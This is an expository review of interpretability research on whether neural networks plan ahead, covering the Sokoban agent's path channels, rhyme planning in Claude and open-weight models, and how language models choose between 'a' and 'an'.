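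The edit is steering with the probe's own weights. The researchers took *w*, the list of 32 weights for a class such as "right", and added it to *g*, the list of numbers stored at a square. The probe's score for "right" was *w* · *g*, and it becomes

*w* · (*g* + *w*) = *w* · *g* + |*w*|²

The score at the edited square must therefore rise whatever the network does, so the informative results are those at the other squares and in the agent's moves.

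The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for one movement direction at the start of the long route until the agent had made that first move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random probe |
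|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between random probes. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained directions still did much better, particularly in the third layer.

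A simplified level shows what such an edit has to achieve. The level is an empty room of 5 × 5 squares, with columns a to e from left to right and rows 1 to 5 from bottom to top. It has one box on c4 and one target on c2, and the agent starts on c5, directly above the box. The short solution is to push down twice. The experimenter adds "right" at c4 and "never" at c3. If the edit works as it did in the successful trials, the plan for the box changes as follows.

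| Square | Before | After | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | down | right | the experimenter |
| c3 | down | never | the experimenter |
| d4 | never | down | the network |
| d3 | never | down | the network |
| d2 | never | left | the network |

Before the edit, the agent moves down twice. Afterward, it moves left, down, **right**, up, right, **down**, **down**, right, down, **left**, with the pushes in bold. With the rewards given earlier, the short solution earns 11 − 0.2 = 10.8 and the long one earns 11 − 1.0 = 10.0, so the edit makes the agent do slightly worse.

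The experimenter supplied only the first push of the new route, and the network had to produce the rest. The first two moves, left and down, touch no box but take the agent to b4, the only square from which it can push the box right. A representation of a later push changed the earlier moves that prepare for it, which is what backward planning means for language models.

The levels in this experiment were simple, and Taufeeque and colleagues got weaker results on hard ones. Their edit changed the stored numbers by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for one direction to a chosen level and set the scores for the other classes to zero. Editing a box's direction produced the intended push 49.3% of the time on average, while editing the agent's direction worked 7.1% of the time. Many of the failures for boxes involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers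 counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end, the figures rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

The two studies' results differ most on the agent's own path, where Bush and colleagues had success rates above 90%. Differences between the experiments can explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues edited several squares throughout an episode in which the agent had to walk a long way, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's current square at arbitrary moments. While the agent is pushing a box, the box's route largely determines the agent's steps, so changing the stored walking direction would have little effect. Both results fit the idea that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

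### Path channels and competing routes

A probe combines many numbers, and some of them may predict a move without helping to cause it, like the unused unit in the network that counts in twos. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did not need probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which store future movements directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. The other channels mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

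When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not account for the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%. This experiment complements the edits because it removes states that the network produced for itself. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more than the best probe result of 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rate rose from 20.7% with probes to 53.2% with channel edits.

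Because the plan is stored so simply, the researchers could examine the weights that build it. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start short pieces of route beside them. Others, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen those pieces. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, where the box would have come from. Other kernels start a turn by activating a different direction, but they are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. In this limited way, the network has learned what its moves do without being given a model of the game.

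Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the route and erase it, so another route can grow. In one large level, a route growing back from the target went up from a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall travelled back and weakened the route until the other branch at the junction, which led to the solution, could take over. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and drew it through the wall.

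They repeated this test on sudden drops in a route's activation across 512 levels. Changing the sign of the neighbouring negative value prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. So the mechanism explains most of the long-range revisions and about half of the short-range ones. This provides a causal explanation for the route changes that the earlier pictures only showed.

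When two routes both work, the channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until only the direction with the strongest activation remains. The researchers built a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but within two steps only one remained. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

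The network usually chooses the shorter route, but it does not seem to measure length. A route grows only a few squares per tick, so a short one normally connects first. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

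### Whether the agent searches

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans by an evaluative search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned against this view, with low confidence, because they had failed to find a value for each plan and because the benefit of extra time did not track how much work a standard search program needed on the same level. The 2025 work on path channels largely agrees with Bush and colleagues and describes the process as bidirectional search. The agreement is not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers.

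The Sokoban agent fits the definition of search used for Leela much better than Leela does. It represents competing routes at the same time, obstacles eliminate those that fail, and a known mechanism selects one of the rest. But the agent evaluates routes crudely, by whether and how strongly they connect, and the test with the 13-square route shows that this can differ from how good a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the activations as similar to a value function, and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. That label requires a planning mechanism and also depends on what counts as the network's goal.

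The mechanism does not seem specific to one training run. Four other DRC networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. Both groups also report some evidence of plans in a network without recurrent memory. Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route.

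### Keeping a plan and giving it up

The agent can store a push for later while it does something else. Suppose two boxes must cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel holds "down" for that square well in advance, while a short-term channel holds "right". The active "right" keeps "down" out of the short-term channels until the first box has moved, and then "down" replaces it. The network thus represents the second push before the first one happens, and this representation helps cause the second push. This is a more direct form of forward planning than in Leela.

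The agent can revise its stored plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it onto a worse plan and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. Some theories, discussed in a later section, treat this kind of persistence toward a result as a mark of purpose. But the researchers edited only one square, and they suggest that the old plan, still stored in the rest of the memory, may explain part of the recovery by overriding the edit.

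The network does not always revise its plan when a better one becomes available. Bush and colleagues removed a wall during some episodes, which opened a shorter route for a box. The network switched to the new route in three of their five examples and kept the old one in the other two. They suggest that the network may mark some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. The competition between directions could produce the same result without such a marker, because an established route suppresses new ones wherever they cross it.

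## A language model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line

In both chess and Sokoban, the value of a move depends on the moves that follow, so training directly favored networks that took later moves into account. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, which might not lead it to plan any further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets.

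If the model improvised the carrot couplet, it would combine rhyme and meaning only when choosing the last word. After "His hunger was like a starving", some of its features would promote words that rhyme, others would promote words that fit the meaning, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both promoted it. "Rabbit" should then first become active near the end of the second line, whereas if the model planned, it should already be active at the line break.

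### How an attribution graph works

To find out, the researchers had to follow the computation through units they could interpret. Individual neurons are poor units for this, since many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that does nearly the same work with features, most of which are inactive on any given token. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The estimated MLP output at layer *l* is a sum over all layers *k* up to and including *l*:

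*m̂*(*l*) = Σ *D*(*k*, *l*) *a*(*k*)

Here *a*(*k*) lists the activation of each feature at layer *k*, and *D*(*k*, *l*) is a learned matrix. Training brings the estimate *m̂*(*l*) close to the true output *m*(*l*) while keeping most feature activations at zero. The researchers then label a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference *m*(*l*) − *m̂*(*l*) as an "error node", which they cannot interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is constant for that prompt. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each of these influences. The researchers start from the word the model produced, work backward, discard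 whatever contributes little, and group similar features by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves part of the planning mechanism unexplained. A graph can show that information from the line break reaches the end of the line, but not why the attention heads at the end attend to the line break. In another case from the same study, the graph missed an important interaction because the interaction worked by changing where the heads attended.

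### From "it" to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" did not look like improvisation. Read forward from the first line, its main path was:

1. Features active at "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These were active at the line break, before the second line began.
3. The features for possible final words supported other features, at the end of the second line, that promote saying "rabbit".
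4. Those features raised the probability of the word itself.

Other groups of features favoured words with an "ab" sound, which echoes "grab".

The two candidates resemble the competing routes in the Sokoban agent's memory, except that they are words rather than whole lines. Lindsey and colleagues do not describe the model working out what it could write with each word and comparing the results. This is lookahead with more than one possible ending, which falls short of search. The plan also persists differently from a Sokoban route. The model cannot revise the activations at the line break once it has moved on, so if it changed its plan partway through the line, the new plan would have to form at a later token.

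### Changing the planned word

An attribution graph describes the substitute model and is only indirect evidence of how Claude works, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, and injected features for other words and other rhymes. As the graph predicted, these changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

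The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature they had found in another poem. The "green" feature responds to that word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. The intervention affected the final word only when applied at the line break. The suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, since the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. The injection's failure elsewhere is more informative, because a feature that simply pushed the model toward saying "green" should have worked at least as well near the end of the line. This suggests that the model retrieves the planned word specifically from the line break, making it the planning site in this couplet.

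These results concern the last word, so they are evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like". It contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, without injecting anything, the model replaced this phrase with one that suited "habit", the other candidate in the graph. The representation of the planned last word had therefore helped cause an earlier word that prepared for it.

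To see whether the plan shapes the whole line, they let the model rewrite the second line from the start, drawing 500 samples for each experiment. The structure of the line changed to reach whichever word they had planted. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Two of the successes show what happened to the second line:

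| Second line | After "The silver moon casts its gentle light" | After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Illuminating the peaceful night | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might |
| With "green" injected | Upon the meadow's verdant green | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green |
| With "rabbit" injected | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit |

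None of the altered lines rhymes. If the model rechecked the rhyme at the end of the line, it might have avoided a word that doesn't fit, so the rhyme seems to affect the line mainly through the choice of the planned word. But the injection could have been strong enough to override a later check.

The altered lines vary widely in how much they lead up to their last words. "Hop and bounce" leads up to "rabbit", but several of the "green" lines only add the word to another adjective, as in "helpful and green", which makes little sense in a poem about a bot named Claude. The injected word's position at the end of the line is evidence of planning, because a general push toward rabbits as a subject might also produce "hop" but could put "rabbit" anywhere in the line. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as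 the word itself, and the 70% may include some near matches.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other planned words, or the model does not always plan, and they could not tell which. The 70% figure does not help to decide, because it measures how often the model follows a plan planted in it, not how often it makes its own.

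The examples are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their tools bias which cases they can present. They offer the cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Later experiments with open-weight models test whether it extends to other models.

The strength of the interventions also raises the earlier worry that steering can activate a normally idle mechanism. The researchers usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes beyond switching it off. In one of their experiments on language, replacing antonym features with synonym features took six times the synonym features' normal activation. The test at each token partly answers this worry, since the same intervention had an effect only at the line break.

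Some agreement between the graphs and the interventions is also automatic. The method fixes activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the lines the model writes, which are better evidence than changes in other features.

### The Jacobian lens and a second couplet

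In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, without using a transcoder. Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies representations by their average effect on what the model may say, now or later.

A small change to the activations *h*(*l*, *i*) at one layer and position alters the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier number. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions with *j* at or after *i*:

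*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *j*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *i*)

The model normally converts its final activations into token scores by rescaling them and multiplying by a matrix *W*. Applying the same steps to *J*(*l*)*h* gives the lens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*l*)*h*))

The result ranks the tokens that the state *h* tends to make the model output. In a single prompt, a state can lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt, so averaging over many prompts keeps the tendency that holds across contexts.

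Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of *WJ*(*l*). Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations and holds meaningful content only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

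Their couplet begins "The soldier marched into the night," and Sonnet 4.5 completes it with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already gave "fight" as the planned rhyme. The researchers then exchanged "fight" for "light". Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for these words. They estimated the amount of each direction in *h*, which gives a pair of numbers *c*, and swapped the two numbers to get *c*′. The new state was

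*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

If *h* contained three units of "fight" and one of "light" before the swap, it would contain one of "fight" and three of "light" afterward, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "morning light".

This experiment improves on the injections of "green" because both "fight" and "light" rhyme with "night", so the altered line still completes the couplet, and because the swap reuses amounts that the model itself had produced. But the change in the last word is close to automatic, since the lens direction for "light" by definition tends to make the model say "light" at some point, and the researchers applied the swap at every token.

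The change from "coming" to "morning" is the evidence of backward planning, since the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee it. But "morning" is closely associated with "light", so the swap might have favoured it directly as a related word, not as preparation for the ending. The swap also covered every token, so it can't show where planning takes place. Gurnee and colleagues tested such swaps more widely on factual questions, for example by replacing "spider" with "ant" in a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 such questions in Sonnet 4.5, but this is weak evidence of how often a swap would redirect a couplet.

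They used a larger set of couplets to compare methods of reading a planned rhyme from the line break. The Jacobian lens recovered more rhymes than the logit lens, an older method that applies *W* directly to earlier activations. The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's next-token predictions, recovered almost none. At a line break, the next token carries little information about the coming rhyme, so a method trained to predict the next token will tend to miss the plan. However, each direction in the Jacobian lens corresponds to a single token, so a planned word that the model writes as several tokens may appear only as a fragment or not at all.

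Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a different method, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. For the original carrot couplet in another recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, the result was similar, and the sentences described "rabbit" as the planned ending in advance. As with a probe, this output alone does not show that the model uses the information.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except any for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets scored well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The result is consistent with planned rhymes depending on the J-space, but losing a sonnet's theme and argument would also lower its score.

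## Choosing between "a" and "an" for a word not yet written

Many lines can lead up to the same rhyme, so it is hard to say which words in a couplet prepare for its ending. The English indefinite article is a much smaller case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The right article depends on the sound of a word the model has not written yet.

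Research on this choice predates the work on couplets. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) gave GPT-2 Large a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an". Copying a single neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the difference between the two articles' scores. The neuron's output directly raises the score of "an", but the experiment does not show what activates the neuron.

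A model may choose between "a" and "an" using only the words it has already seen. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found attention heads in GPT-2 that activate neurons that predict a particular next word, but only in certain contexts. One head helps to predict the second "as" in "as early as" but is inactive before the "as" in "such as". Another head could have learned which phrases usually come before "an". To show planning, experimenters have to find a representation of the upcoming noun and show that it affects the article.

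### Two conditions, two tokens apart

Hanna and Ameisen apply their two conditions to this case. A representation of "accountant" that is active at "is" must help cause the model to write "accountant" two tokens later (forward planning) and "an" before it (backward planning). "An" would be wrong before most other nouns, whereas "is" in their Texas example would come next whatever the capital was called.

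An earlier version of Hanna and Ameisen's paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, called this definition "stringent". Dong and colleagues had treated a successful probe as a sign of planning, so Hanna and Ameisen use an experiment on stories to defend the definition's demand for causal evidence. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose. In Llama-3-8B, its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first.

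They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models wrote the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still wrote the original one. The information the probe had found therefore had little effect on the choice of animal. This does not rule out a plan, because the researchers changed only one position, and a model could have stored a plan at earlier tokens or recomputed the animal from the first sentence.

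### Recall and planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an" in five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall for each article, which is the share of descriptions requiring that article for which the model chose it.

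All five models had a recall above 80% for "a", but the two smallest chose "a" every time. Recall of "an" rose with size and passed 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model. Even that model seldom prepares for a rhyme when it writes couplets. When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models wrote the expected noun fairly often, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time.

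The researchers traced the choice of article by building attribution graphs like those for Claude, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". They activated features that raise the scores of the articles, and these features made "an" the most likely next token. The "accountant" features also respond to the word in ordinary text, so they do not seem specific to planning.

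The researchers then used a fixed rule to select planning features for every item. A feature had to be active at "is" and either raise the score of the expected noun or respond to that noun in at least five of its ten strongest examples. The rule concerns only the noun, so an effect on the article is not a by-product of the selection.

The researchers set these features to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. On "an" items, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying raised it considerably. Neither change had much effect on "a" items. As a baseline, they did the same to an equal number of randomly selected features that were also active at "is". Zeroing the random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help.

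The contrast between the articles suggests that "a" is the default. A model may well represent "baker" before it writes "a baker", but it would have written "a" anyway. In these experiments, only "an" gives good evidence of backward planning.

Increasing the planning features fivefold also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed without intervention. They evidently can use the planned noun to choose the article but do not always do so. These two models had many active planning features on the "an" items they got right and far fewer on those they got wrong. The 14-billion model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either. A later section discusses why training might lead larger models to form these states more reliably. A fivefold increase may exceed anything a model produces on its own, so the zeroing results are better evidence of how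 the models normally choose "an".

These measurements concern only the article. The evidence for forward planning comes from a different experiment, where the researchers boosted the same features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun even when nothing in the story called for it, but they seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This shows that the features can produce the noun. A stronger test would be to remove the features while the model completes the original sentences and check whether it still writes "accountant".

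### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiments with two other kinds of agreement. One used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". The other used Spanish descriptions. After a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, for example, the model should write "el pulpo" (the octopus).

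| Task | Items | Recall of the less common form | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | 458 | "an": none in the two smallest models, above 80% at 14 billion | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| is/are | 360 | "is": poor below 8 billion, perfect from 8 billion | Clear for "is" only |
| el/la | 411 | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 60% | Little for either |

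In the verb task, the small models could do the subtraction. Even after the wrong verb, they gave the right number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". Larger models were more sensitive to the verb and tended to write "1" when given "is" where "are" was correct. Features for the coming number were most common when the answer was 1, so the missing effect on "are" may be partly because there were few features to change.

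Spanish was harder, and the models had few planning features for the Spanish nouns. Those features often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese. The result therefore provides little evidence on whether this kind of planning extends to gender in a model that is strong in Spanish.

They also tested ten sentences in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, much as English speakers count cattle by the head. When they replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, the models switched to the other noun's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. The result is encouraging, but ten sentences is a very small sample.

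### Whether "accountant" raises "an" directly

The model could produce these results without working out which article the noun needs. If the direction of the "accountant" feature happened to overlap with the direction the model uses to score "an", the feature would raise that score by simple addition. Suppose a model detects that an article is due and gives "a" a score of 5 and "an" a score of 4. If the "accountant" feature adds 2 to the score for "an", the model will favor "an", 6 to 5, even if no other part of the network responds to the noun.

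Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values, so the planning features could affect the article only by changing its score directly. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features, probably the ones that raise the scores of "a" and "an".

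This reply is strong for the English articles but weaker for the other tasks, because direct effects were somewhat larger for "is" and "are", and in Chinese they were about half as large as the full effects. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some Chinese measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features directly make them more likely.

A direct effect would not clearly disqualify the model. A state representing "accountant" would still cause both "an" and "accountant", which is all the two conditions require. The objection matters only if backward planning also needs an intermediate step that depends on which article suits the noun. Hanna and Ameisen seem to want something like this, since they describe backward planning as reasoning back from a goal, but they do not include it in their definition.

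### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

Another deflationary explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then prepare for "accountant" only in the sense that writing the first syllable of a word prepares for the second.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", which the models are much less likely to store as a unit. This reply helps only a little, because it concerns a different task and a model could store "is 1" as a short phrase too. The model also may not need to represent a later word to choose the verb. It could write "is" because it has worked out that one dog remains, whether or not it is about to write "1". Facts about the subject do not determine the article in the same way, since the same person can be "a lawyer" or "an attorney".

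The researchers' other results are better evidence against a stored phrase, and suggest that the noun and its article are at least partly separate. If "accountant" were part of a stored phrase, boosting its features in a story should tend to produce the whole phrase, but the models usually wrote the noun without "a" or "an" before it. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases.

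Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested the idea more directly with invented words. They studied three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. Kim and Lee trained a classifier to tell from a word's embedding whether it takes "a" or "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound. The classifier was also right about almost all exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so it was not relying only on the first letter.

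The classifier gave them a direction *d* for this distinction. They generated 500 artificial embeddings, removed the part of each along *d*, and added back a chosen amount:

*z*(*α*) = *z* + *αd*

Here *z* is the artificial embedding without its *d* part, and *α* sets how strongly the invented word resembles words that take "an". They put the word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", which does not indicate the English article, and asked the models to translate the sentence into English. As *α* increased, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an".

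No model could have stored a phrase containing a word it had never seen, so this is strong evidence that these models can choose the article based on a general feature of the noun. That feature may not be the noun's sound itself, because changing *α* had a much weaker and less consistent effect when Kim and Lee asked the models whether the word began with a vowel sound.

They also looked for predictions of the noun in the models' activations on ordinary Wikipedia text. A linear map from the activations just before the article predicted the word after the article, and in late layers its top five guesses included the correct word about 90% of the time. They had kept only cases where the model itself predicted both words correctly, but the map did much worse on other word pairs selected in the same way. They then traced *d* back through this map to find a direction in the activations before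 the article. Setting the activations along that direction to their average for the other article made the models switch articles in 84% to 90% of cases at the most effective layers. The result was similar in a model with 70 billion parameters.

This intervention is reasonably sized, since it uses average values from real text, but its meaning is uncertain. By the late layers, the model may already have chosen "an", which is a clue that the next word starts with a vowel. The map could have learned to use this clue, in which case the direction that Kim and Lee changed may partly represent the article and not the noun. The model does seem to forecast the noun, because the article alone cannot explain how the map identified the particular noun so often. It is less certain that this forecast caused the choice of article, because the intervention worked only in the final layers, where the model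 is about to write "a" or "an".

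## Rhyming couplets in open-weight models

Outsiders cannot repeat the "rabbit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the transcoder, but they can run similar experiments on open-weight models. The results published in 2026 seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 models they tested, including some with only one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets by Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that relies on the line break, where Claude's plan was. A reported replication in two small models actually concerned a different position in the text.

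Much of the conflict comes from running three claims together:

- **The information is present.** An experimenter can read the coming rhyme from the activations.
- **Injecting it is enough.** Putting a different rhyme into the activations changes the line.
- **The model normally depends on it.** When nobody interferes, the model gets its rhyme from that state.

Whether activations are evidence of planning also depends on their position. Activations at the last word of the first line must carry that word's sound. If an experimenter changes the activations at "fright" to resemble those for "fear", the model may go on to rhyme with "fear". That alone doesn't show planning, because the model would have done the same if the prompt had said "fear". A line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. It could still be a copy of the first line's final sound rather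 than a choice of the word that will end the second line.

### Steering toward a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen-3 families, nearly all in both a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. They chose ten sets of rhyming words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each set. They computed the mean-difference steering vectors described earlier from 85 of these lines and tested them on the other 20, sampling 50 second lines for each. They report results from the layer and position where steering worked best, so the figures are the largest effects they achieved by steering one token.

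Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models wrote the new rhyme about as often as they wrote the correct one without steering. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

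To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the same model supply the missing word. Given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the model has nothing to rhyme with, so it will favour an "-ight" word only if the remaining words suggest one. All 23 models produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. The steered lines suggested the new rhyme about as strongly as the unsteered lines suggested the original.

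A weakness of this measure is that a first line about nightfall may lead to a second line about the moon and stars, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines end in a different rhyme. But a vector averaged over lines ending in words like "night" and "bright" may encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound. A line also gets full credit if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, so the measure does not show that the model planned the line from the start.

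The vectors seem to control a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer toward "night" or "light", which both fit the couplet, they could change either word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. By contrast, the features that Anthropic's researchers injected into Claude stood for single words.

Maar and colleagues also steered models as they answered questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and intervened at the end of questions like "What large mammal is endangered?" In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" toward the matching article. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about that other noun would have.

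This is weaker evidence of backward planning than the experiments on articles in Qwen-3. Each vector contrasts a noun that follows "an" with a noun that follows "a", so it may carry the article as well as the noun. Steering might then change only the article, and the noun would change to fit it. The researchers addressed a similar possibility in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B, which had to complete "Now there" with "is 1" or "are 3". For one question, steering led to "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone could not have produced the new number. But the vector could have carried both words, and across the test questions it changed "3" to "1" in only 9% of cases.

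### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to find out when a model starts to use the rhyme. Qwen-3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and Qwen-3 models of different sizes completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers traced what had produced the last word. In one of them, the 14-billion model completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models shared a circuit:

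1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others mark its sound, here "-ayed".
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of the rhyme.
3. A few words before the end, features that respond to the approaching end of a line become active. They make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy the "-ayed" features from there.
4. The copied features stay active until the model writes a word that fits.

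Boosting the features for an approaching line end made most models rhyme more than two tokens too early. Sometimes they rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Strongly suppressing these features cut the rhyme rate from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models.

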